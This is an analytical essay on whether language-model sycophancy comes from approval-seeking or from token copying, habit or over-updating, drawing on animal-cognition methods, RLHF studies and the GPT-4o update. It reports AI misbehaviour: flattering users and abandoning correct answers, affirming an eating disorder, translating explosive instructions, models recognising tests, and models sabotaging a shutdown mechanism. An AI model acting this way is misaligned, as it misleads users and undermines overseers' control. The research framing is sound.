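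We can make the same mistake about approval-seeking. A man who agrees with his boss in a meeting seldom thinks "agreeing will raise her opinion of me". More often, disagreeing feels uncomfortable. If we said that a model seeks approval only when it has an explicit plan for winning someone over, the same standard would rule out most human approval-seeking. For both people and models, we should ask whether some representation of the other person's approval helped to produce the answer.

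### When the higher explanation is the more economical one

The canon might still be defensible as a starting assumption that evidence can overturn. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober considers the canon as a claim about prior probabilities, which we assign before seeing the evidence. On this reading, any given organism is more likely to have only lower mental states than to have higher ones as well. Sober compares this to assuming that a basket we have never looked into is more likely to contain no apples than one, and more likely to contain one than two. That may be true of some baskets, but we would want a reason to believe it.

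He also shows that a higher explanation can be simpler. In experiments, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to choose food that an opaque barrier hid from its rival, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. It also went for food more often when the dominant animal had not watched the experimenters put it there. One could explain each result with a separate rule, about opaque barriers, transparent barriers or who was present, or explain them all by saying that the chimpanzee acts on what it thinks its rival has seen.

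Sober compares the two with the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's formula for estimating how well a model will predict new data. A model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the existing data when its adjustable numbers take their best values, minus how many of those numbers it has. In Sober's versions, the separate rules need six adjustable numbers and the account based on what the rival has seen needs two. The rules therefore score better only if they raise the logarithm by more than four, making the data more than about 55 times as probable. The score does not depend on whether a mental state counts as "higher".

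By the same reasoning, a single desire for approval may explain a model's agreement, backing down and praise more simply than a separate low-level explanation for each. The separate explanations could still be better if they predict the model's behaviour much more accurately.

### Is copying the "lower" explanation?

Copying is clearly the lower explanation in one sense, because an induction head doesn't need to represent a user, let alone what the user would like. But Morgan's canon depends on a scale of mental evolution, and the other explanations of the helium case are hard to place on one. One is that the model seeks approval, and another is that it updates too much on its context, treating someone's opinion as evidence about chemistry. Dogs seem to want praise, but they don't treat opinions as evidence about chemistry. By Morgan's standard, excessive in-context updating might therefore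 be the higher explanation and approval-seeking the lower one.

Language models also lack the shared ancestry that biologists rely on. Sober explains that if humans and chimpanzees inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited the mechanism behind it too. This gives us some reason to credit a chimpanzee with a mental state that produces the same behaviour in us. This argument doesn't apply to species that came to behave alike independently, or to language models, which resemble us because developers trained them to predict what people write.

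Training on human writing affects the argument in two opposing ways. People often defer to and flatter one another in writing, so a model that had only learned which words tend to follow which would reproduce some of this. Flattering words are therefore weaker evidence of a wish to please when they come from a language model than when they come from an animal that had come up with them by itself. However, predicting what people write is easier for a system that keeps track of what they think and want, so training may directly encourage the "higher" process.

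*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that a language model can track beliefs. The experimenters gave GPT-3 short stories such as one in which Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, Anna moves it to a basket, and Sean comes back to get it. In other versions, Sean watches Anna move the book. The stories mentioned both places equally often and varied which came first and last, so that a model couldn't succeed just by repeating the latest one. GPT-3 gave the place that fitted Sean's belief a higher probability than the alternative 74.5% of the time, while people who had passed an attention check answered correctly 82.7% of the time. GPT-3 also favoured whichever place the story mentioned first. Since both word position and Sean's knowledge affected its answers, a model can do some copying and some tracking of beliefs at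 once.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had newer models play repeated games against opponents that adapted to them. In one game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers then compared how well three accounts predicted each player's choices: one that learns from payoffs without representing an opponent, one that tracks what the opponent usually does, and one that also considers how the opponent will react. This is much the kind of comparison Sober recommends, since it does not favor the lower account in advance. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to its opponent's sophistication and did better than the human players.

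This looks like the independent evidence that Morgan's qualification requires, at least of an ability to represent what others think. If GPT-5 can anticipate an opponent who is anticipating it, it can probably represent what a user hopes to hear. But it may not use that ability on a given occasion. Summerfield and colleagues likewise distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. In the employer game, three other models earned less than people under ordinary instructions, and all three improved when the experimenters told them to predict the employer's choice first. They evidently had some capacity that they weren't using by default, though higher earnings don't always mean better predictions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more with the extra step even though its predictions were right less often than chance. A model could likewise be able to work out what would please a user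 and still say "hydrogen" because an attention head copied it.

Morgan compared the student of animal minds to a chronometer that studies other timepieces from the outside. It would assume that they all run on a mainspring, as it does, and would be wrong about a kitchen clock driven by weights. Morgan then imagined that the chronometer could take the other clocks apart, find that the kitchen clock had a very different mechanism, and decline to say what the kitchen clock's psychology was. We can similarly open up language models, and we shouldn't assume that a reply that sounds like ours came from a mechanism like ours, or that the mechanism must be simpler.

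### A worked example

The disagreement over defaults is easier to follow with numbers. Bayes' theorem, in the form that uses odds, keeps our starting opinion separate from the strength of the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the model seeks approval ÷ probability of the evidence if it copies)

These numbers are illustrative, not taken from the experiments that have varied a model's audience. Suppose the odds of approval-seeking against copying start at 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of approval-seeking if these are the only two explanations. The model then agrees with a user's mistake. If this agreement has a probability of 0.8 under both explanations, we multiply the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is 1, so they stay at 1 to 4. A thousand more cases of agreement wouldn't change the odds either, as long as each case is equally likely under both explanations.

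Next, we leave the user's opinion in the prompt but tell the model that the user will never see the answer, and the rate of agreement drops. Suppose approval-seeking predicts this drop with probability 0.7 and copying predicts it with probability 0.1. The odds of approval-seeking then rise sevenfold, to 7 to 4, or about 64%. If the rate had not dropped, the odds would have fallen to a third of their earlier value (0.3 ÷ 0.9), which is 1 to 12, or about 8%. This test could therefore have counted against approval-seeking, whereas another case of agreement could not.

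Someone who takes the canon seriously might start at odds of 1 to 50 instead. After the same drop, their odds would be 7 to 50, a probability of about 12%, and after a second, independent result of equal strength, they would be nearly even. Repeating the test with new chemistry questions probably wouldn't count as independent, but a similar drop in praise might. So a cautious starting point delays the conclusion but doesn't prevent it, although we can still ask, as Sober does, where the 1 to 50 came from.

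The factor of seven also depends on background assumptions. If the experimenter hid the answer from the user by removing the user's message from the prompt, the model would have nothing left to copy, so we would expect a drop even if it were only copying. The same result would then provide almost no evidence about whether the model seeks approval or only copies.

How strongly a result supports approval-seeking also depends on which rival explanation we compare it with. A trained habit of agreeing might weaken when the prompt stops resembling an ordinary conversation, so perhaps the habit explanation predicts a drop in agreement with probability 0.35. The result that favours approval-seeking over copying by seven to one would then favour it over habit by only two to one. To distinguish approval-seeking from habit more clearly, an experimenter would have to keep the conversation as ordinary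 as possible and change only what the model believes about who will read its answer.

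## Turning approval-seeking into predictions that can fail

To weigh a result in this way, we need to know how likely it was under each explanation. That is fairly easy to estimate for token copying, because the model can only copy a word that is in the prompt. It is harder for approval-seeking, because almost any reply could be an attempt to please somebody. A useful definition therefore has to specify what an approval-seeking model would not do.

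### A working definition

A model seeks approval in a given setting if it meets four conditions:

- It represents an approver, such as the user or a grader, and what that approver likes.
- Its behaviour changes when that representation changes.
- When something blocks its usual way of winning approval, it finds another.
- The behaviour weakens when no approval is available.

The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. Psychologists who study animals took a similar approach. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of research on actions and habits, they made progress by calling an action goal-directed if it responds to changes in whether it causes its consequences and in how much those consequences are worth. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard experiments. In one, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then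 presses less when the experimenters deliver the same food whether or not it presses. In the other, the animal learns one action for food pellets and another for sugar solution, then eats or drinks its fill of one. If its actions are goal-directed, it should now favour the action that earns the other.

The requirement that a model represent an approver comes from Højmark and colleagues, who treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks. For example, a model might follow rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. Their definition, like the working definition, covers both a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it only to avoid modification.

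The condition about finding another way is the hardest for a fixed habit to meet. Suppose a user answers hydrogen, but the developer's instructions require the model to report the answer in an official key, which is helium. If the model seeks approval, rather than only having a habit of agreeing, it should try something else, such as praising the user's reasoning or calling hydrogen a very natural guess. This would be better evidence of approval-seeking if the model rarely did such things when it was free to agree.

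### Ward and colleagues' test of intent

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for separating the outcomes an agent intended from side effects. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too. Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, so he intended to get the money and the loss of the car was a side effect.

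In the helium case, the action is saying "hydrogen", the alternative is saying "helium", and the outcome is the user's approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model values approval at 3 and a correct answer at 1. Hydrogen is then worth 3 and helium 1. If the user were going to approve of either answer, helium would be worth 4 and hydrogen still 3, so the model would no longer have a reason to prefer hydrogen. The general condition is:

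value of the chosen action ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the chosen action would have left it

Here 3 ≤ 4, so the model intended to win approval. Its reply also leaves the user with a false belief. But if the user were going to keep that belief whatever the model said, hydrogen would still be worth 3 and helium 1, so misleading the user was a side effect. Guaranteeing approval should make no difference for a model that copies the word, or one that has come to think hydrogen is probably correct.

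An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Ward and colleagues give the example of a donor who wants to help people, look good to friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose our model values approval at 2, avoiding an argument at 2 and accuracy at 1. Answering "hydrogen" is worth 4 because it wins approval and avoids an argument. Guaranteeing approval raises the value of answering "helium" only to 3, but guaranteeing both approval and no argument raises it to 5. In such cases, Ward and colleagues look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative as good, and they count everything in the set as intended. So if a model still says "hydrogen" after we guarantee approval, we have learned only that approval wasn't a sufficient reason on its own.

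The agent's beliefs also matter. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death. Similarly, a model that says "hydrogen" to a user who loves agreement may not have intended to please anyone. A model also cannot intend to win approval that it believes it cannot affect.

Because we can't look up what a model values, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the test, in which the experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always adapts in the best way and departs from its default only for a definite gain. The second assumption matters because, if a model cares about approval and not at all about accuracy, guaranteeing approval makes the two answers equally good to it, and it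 might keep saying "hydrogen" out of indifference.

In one trial of the behavioural test, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat, but recommended the aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. By this test's standard, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed in the system prompt to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and tried a new hint when the user said "apple" instead.

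In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence affected the model in some way besides telling it that the user already had this knowledge.

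The same problem affects the helium case. "I believe the answer is hydrogen, but I'll be just as happy if you say helium" guarantees approval, but it makes the user sound less sure, so a model that treats the user's opinion as evidence would also move back towards helium. "I'm certain it's hydrogen, and I've already given you five stars" avoids this, although the model might still care what the user thinks after the rating.

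### Five changes to the helium case

No single change to the prompt separates all six explanations, so we need several.

The simplest test is to remove the shared words. Chen and colleagues replaced the name of the answer with a description, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", and checked that the description contained none of the answer's content words.

An experimenter can also attribute the claim to someone other than the user. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to a friend, a professor or a textbook, among others. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes between a novice friend, an expert friend and an expert with no connection to the user. This helps because agreeing with a user's friend might still please the user, but the friend's claim about chemistry is good evidence only if the friend knows some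 chemistry.

Shapira and colleagues removed the user as audience by telling models that only a private grader would see the answer. They told models in both versions that the score depended only on factual correctness. A model that believed this and sought the grader's approval should answer "helium" whether or not the user would see the answer.

Reversing the approver's tastes is harder, because a model that reads "I like it when people disagree with me" in the prompt might disagree because it takes this as an instruction. Højmark and colleagues instead train copies of a model on documents with opposite accounts of what a grader rewards. They avoid putting the preference in the prompt because the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

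Finally, the user can make no factual claim at all, and simply ask "Are you sure?" or request comments on a poem.

The first four prediction columns below cover how the model's tendency to give the user's wrong answer is predicted to change from the original case. The last column covers backing down and overpraising.

| Explanation | No shared words | Claim credited to someone else | User cannot see the answer | Approver's tastes reversed | No factual claim |
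|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token copying | Disappears | Unchanged if the wording is similar | Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither |
| Excessive in-context updating | Unchanged | Persists, and grows with the source's reliability | Unchanged | Unchanged | Backs down if it treats doubt as evidence; no reason to overpraise |
| Trained habit of agreeing | Unchanged, unless a set phrase triggers the habit | Weaker | Unchanged, or a little weaker in an unfamiliar set-up | Unchanged | Only if training rewarded these too |
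| Playing an agreeable character | Unchanged | Weaker | Weaker only if the character wants to be liked | Reverses if the character adapts to people's tastes | Both |
| Seeking the user's approval | Unchanged | Weaker, unless the user seems to share the view | Much weaker | Reverses | Whichever this user would like |
| Seeking a grader's approval | Unchanged | Depends on what the grader rewards | Unchanged if the grader's tastes stay the same | Reverses | Whichever the grader rewards |

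Reversing the approver's tastes is the most informative change for our question, because both kinds of approval-seeking predict that the behaviour will reverse too, while the first three explanations do not. More than one explanation may apply at once. If hiding the answer from the user cut agreement from 60% of questions to 45%, approval-seeking might explain part of the behaviour and excessive updating the rest.

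When a change has no effect, the experimenter may have failed to change the model's beliefs. Research on habits has the same difficulty. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if experimenters don't reduce the value of an outcome enough, they can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Shapira and colleagues guarded against this problem by asking the models who would receive the answer and by adding a side task in which the best choice depended on the recipient. These checks show that a model knew who its audience was and could act on that knowledge.

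### Explanations that the table cannot separate

Suppose training has left a model with the fixed assumption that its audience is always watching and always likes agreement. The model represents an approver and aims to please them, but it never checks who the audience is or what they like. In all five columns, it could behave exactly like a model with a habit of agreeing. To separate the two, we could block agreement and see whether the model finds another way to please, or find the assumption inside the model and change it directly. If neither is possible, the evidence doesn't justify choosing "habit" over "approval-seeking". *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that showing an action is a habit is not straightforward, even though many studies identify habits by what fails to change them.

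A network playing an agreeable character that wants to be liked should behave the same way as a network that itself seeks the user's approval. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change the character, for instance to the blunt examiner described earlier.

We also can't distinguish seeking the user's approval from seeking the approval of a grader who rewards whatever pleases users, unless the user and the grader want different things. Teaching a model only what the grader wants may not separate them, because the model may assume the user wants the same. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models inferred one party's preferences from another's, which they call belief transfer. For example, a model that learned EU law favoured a certain coding style concluded that OpenAI's leadership did too. They therefore taught one copy of each model that two parties had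 opposite preferences, taught a second copy the reverse, and measured how far the models' behaviour followed the grader's preferences.

As long as a grader rewards accuracy, a model that seeks the grader's approval will give the correct answer, "helium", as often as a model that tries to be truthful.

### What each kind of evidence allows us to say

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like failures in AI often makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence: behavioural, which shows what a model does; functional, which shows what its behaviour leads to; and causal-mechanistic, which shows why the behaviour happens.

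Suppose a model gives the user's wrong answer on 40 of 100 questions that it otherwise gets right. Depending on what else the researchers have shown, they could describe this in several ways:

| Evidence | What the researchers have shown | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The rate, under stated prompts and a stated scoring rule | "The model adopted the user's wrong answer on 40 of 100 questions." |
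| Functional | A consistent effect on people across varied users and wordings | "Students who relied on the model made more mistakes." |
| Causal-mechanistic, about the prompt | Adding or removing the opinion changes the answer, and other differences in the prompt don't explain it | "The user's opinion caused the model to switch." |
| Causal-mechanistic, about approval | The answer follows what the model believes the user would like, and the rival explanations fail | "The model switched because it expected the user to approve." |

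Even the behavioural claim has to specify how replies are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies for signs of misalignment, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and how they treated borderline scores.

The levels don't have to be established in order, so researchers can show why a model switches without first showing that the switch harms anyone. They also don't have to look inside the model, because Gupta and colleagues accept behaviour as causal-mechanistic evidence if it keeps following the same objective when incentives change. This would satisfy Dennett, but someone who thinks wants are inner states would still ask for evidence of the inner state.

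Gupta and colleagues say that claims about intent are unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence, and that authors who lack it should use weaker wording. This is a good rule, but causal-mechanistic evidence covers many kinds of cause, including a training signal or a feature of the prompt, so the table has two causal-mechanistic rows.

Some wording implies an aim without naming one. For example, Gupta and colleagues' glossary defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to "tailor its responses" to the user's view. Researchers with only behavioural evidence would do better to say that the responses match the user's view more often than the facts warrant.

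Their checklist asks researchers to write down two to five other explanations in advance and report which ones remain plausible. They show why with a study in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. By the same standard, researchers who have only removed the shared words and found that the model still agrees can rule out token copying, but they can't yet say that the model seeks approval, because excessive updating, a trained habit and an agreeable character all predict the same result.

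## What a model's training history can show

Even if training on human approval made a model sycophantic, it doesn't follow that the model has approval as its aim. Many people assume that it does, and so think they can answer the question without any of these tests. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues even defined sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which makes the motive part of the definition. There is good evidence that human feedback sometimes rewards agreement, but the evidence that this is the main source of sycophancy is mixed.

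### What human feedback rewards

Sharma and colleagues ran four tests on five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants gave warmer comments on a poem, argument or maths solution when the user claimed to like it. They often dropped correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, assistants that could identify the real author often discussed it as Plath's.

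"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether human feedback might be responsible for sycophancy. The study used 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model learned to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies.

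Training on such preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the selected replies repeated users' mistakes and wrong answers less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. The researchers concluded that several factors drive sycophancy, probably including pretraining and training on example dialogues.

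The human preference for agreeable replies looks weaker in later work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies to the less agreeable one in three datasets. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. For moral claims that called for correction, it was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so a developer's choice of dataset matters a great deal. Even justified agreement could be a problem if a model learns from it that agreeing is generally rewarded.

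### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference for agreement in the reward will make a model more sycophantic. They assume an idealised form of RLHF that maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution reweights each possible reply:

probability after training = probability before × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

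Here β sets how hard training pushes for reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every reply either agrees with the user's false belief or corrects it, the change in the probability of agreeing is:

change = p × (1 − p) × (M for agreeing replies − M for correcting replies) ÷ Z

where p is the probability of agreeing before training and M is the average of e^(β × reward) within each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 1, agreeing replies earn a reward of 1 and correcting replies earn 0. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training will then agree about 40% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%, so a model that rarely agrees to begin with is fairly safe from a modest bias. When β is small, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When it is large, a few agreeing replies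 with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average.

The bias in the reward comes from the people who compare replies. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, their preference can be measured as the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the reward model can reproduce these preferences exactly, agreement gets the higher average reward only when the average log-odds across all such pairs is positive. A majority for agreement isn't enough. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the log-odds add up to about +3.6 for the nine and are −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is negative and correction gets the higher average reward.

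Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, they reward the answer because they think it is true, not because it pleases anyone.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also measured this bias in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had earned the higher average reward and fell on the rest.

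### Why the reward does not settle the aim

Choosing among candidates in this way doesn't change the model. It writes the same replies as before, and a separate program picks one. So selecting for approval can make a system's output more sycophantic without giving the model a new aim.

Training could give a model the aim of winning approval, but the reward depends on the reply, not on the reason for it. A model that works out what the user would like to hear gets the same score as one that gives the same reply out of habit or because it trusts the user's opinion too much. Training strengthens whatever produced the reply.

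Training scores can distinguish approval-seeking from a habit of agreeing only where the two lead to different replies. If raters wanted agreement for some users and bluntness for others, a model that worked out each user's tastes would score higher than one that always agreed. If raters leaned slightly towards agreement everywhere, always agreeing would score nearly as well and might be easier to learn. A developer who knows how much the rewarded tastes varied can therefore use the training history to set the starting odds that a model seeks approval, which is better than choosing odds such as 1 to 4 or 1 to 50 arbitrarily. Even when researchers deliberately train a model to please a grader, they have to check what it learned.

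### Models that nobody trained for approval

If models defer to users before any preference training, approval can't be the whole explanation. Unfortunately, studies disagree about how much they do.

Early results conflicted. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that larger versions of Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions more, and that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, increased this further. According to Yao and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist ran a similar test on OpenAI's base models the same year and found little or no sycophancy.

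Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through every stage of training. The results for one of them, OLMo 3 7B, show how much depends on the kind of sycophancy:

| Behaviour | Base model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
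| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Social sycophancy rose most when the model learned from example dialogues, where nobody scores its replies. Agreement with opinions rose most in the last stage, which is built around answers that a program can check. Across all three models and all three tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, other AI models wrote many of the example dialogues, and the developers of those models had used preference training. The new model could therefore have learned to flatter by imitating the dialogues, without ever being rewarded for it.

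The first row of the table seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, but the two studies used different tests. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to citing sources, and had another model judge the written replies. A base model also has no settled role as an assistant, so it may respond to a long, confident rebuttal by predicting that the person being rebutted would concede.

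Yao and colleagues also found that later training increased by two to twenty times the top answer's lead over the runner-up, which by itself makes answers harder to change. Even after they adjusted for this, preference training had no consistent effect on backing down. It made one family of models (Tülu 3) back down less and another (OLMo 2) back down more.

The largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), covers 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 training runs. Huang and Cai inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. One story is about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. In most runs, models were already giving way before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The effect of disagreement on how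 often OLMo 3 7B abandoned the verdict grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, soon after instruction-style text entered the training data. Post-training then raised the average effect in some cases and lowered it in others.

Post-training determined which questions a model gave way on. Models with the same base but different post-training gave way on different questions, even when their averages were similar. A general wish to please the user wouldn't by itself explain this, since the user's words were the same each time.

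Preference training can also make a model sycophantic when nobody has preferred sycophantic replies. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it, although the training data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. For about half the pairs, the developers had simply labelled the reply from a large model as better and the reply from a small one as worse. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and this difference carried over to OLMo. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on these pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

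No person had approved of anything in those pairs. Someone who saw only the finished model might well say that it had learned to seek approval from human raters, and would be wrong about the raters. The model may still seek approval, because a model can also pick up an aim by imitation, but this training history isn't evidence that it does.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product has the same ambiguity. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised almost any idea and supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

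OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in unusual detail. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th and started restoring the old version on the 28th.

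OpenAI wrote that the model "aimed to please the user". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that its goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. Both may be right, but a trained style would explain the same events. If people give more thumbs-up to warm, affirming replies, training on those ratings will make replies warmer and more affirming, even in conversations where that is dangerous. A model that had learned to work out what each user would rate highly would also have praised bad ideas and done well in the trial. The eating-disorder example doesn't help much to distinguish these explanations either, because the user asked for affirmations, and a model that only followed instructions might have written them.

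The quick fix also doesn't show whether the model was seeking approval or only copying. OpenAI reported that new instructions reduced much of the harm, but instructions can change a model's style as well as its estimate of what people want. A comparison between users who liked compliments and users who plainly hated them would have helped, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one. The account explains why the behaviour got worse, which is what the company needed to know to undo it.

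### "It was only trained to predict tokens"

Other people draw the opposite conclusion, that a language model can't want anything because it was trained to predict the next token. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of arguing that language models have no mental states, and concludes that neither is decisive.

The robustness strategy starts from a model's failures. A student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic. Likewise, if a model flatters people who say "I wrote this poem" but not people who make their authorship obvious in other words, we should doubt that it is tracking what they want.

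A system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they read tokens rather than letters. Many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. We also don't know how closely a model's behaviour must resemble ours before the same word applies. These are good reasons not to rely on a single failure, but they are weaker against a pattern of failures that a simpler explanation predicted in advance.

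The etiological strategy appeals to the causes of a model's output, either how developers trained the model or how it computes that output. One version holds that these causes make it unnecessary to say the model wants anything. This follows only if the explanation without wants competes with the one that includes them, and is better. Often the two don't compete. We can explain a person's behaviour through neurons without denying that the person wanted something, and explaining a model's output through matrix multiplication seems no different. The explanation without wants also isn't clearly better. It is simpler, but "it predicts tokens" fits the answers "helium" and "hydrogen" equally well, so we can't use it to predict which one the model will give.

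Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training sometimes offers a real alternative explanation of a model's behavior. Models learn from text full of people describing their experiences, which is a good explanation of why they produce similar descriptions. By the same reasoning, if a model apologizes for flattering a user and says it only did so to make them happy, the apology is poor evidence that it wanted to please them.

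Another version of the strategy uses a model's history to rule out mental states altogether. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text can't reflect any representation of the reader's mind, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system might learn to represent people's minds in order to predict what those people write. They find this especially plausible for RLHF, where the reward comes from an estimate of human preferences. Their reply answers the claim that such representations are impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular model has them.

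They then argue that everyday talk of a model's beliefs and desires is a reasonable starting point, provided we mean something undemanding, such as an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. That is close to the standard for approval-seeking used here, but people's readiness to see a motive in a model's flattery doesn't show that the model meets it.

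Critics who say that a model is "just predicting tokens" often mean that it matches surface patterns in the prompt. Unlike the general statement about training, this claim can be tested against the model's behavior. If it is true, for example, the model will stop saying "hydrogen" once the word is no longer in the prompt.

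## Testing for token copying

Token copying is the easiest of the six explanations to test, because an experimenter only has to remove the shared word from the user's claim. Researchers have run this test on several small open models, and the models often still give the user's answer.

### Why copying is a serious hypothesis

Induction heads continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Chen and colleagues used a prompt that suits induction heads very well, because the model's reply opens with the user's own words.

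*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tracked 34 models. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The paper suggested that these heads, including looser versions that also match similar tokens, account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The evidence was strong for tiny models but mainly correlational for large ones.

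Later work found a smaller role for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off heads in 12 models and tested whether the models could still pick up a task from ten worked examples. Another type of head, which encodes what the task is, mattered much more. With those heads left intact, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing heads at random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the circuit becomes more complex in larger models, but that these models still retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences.

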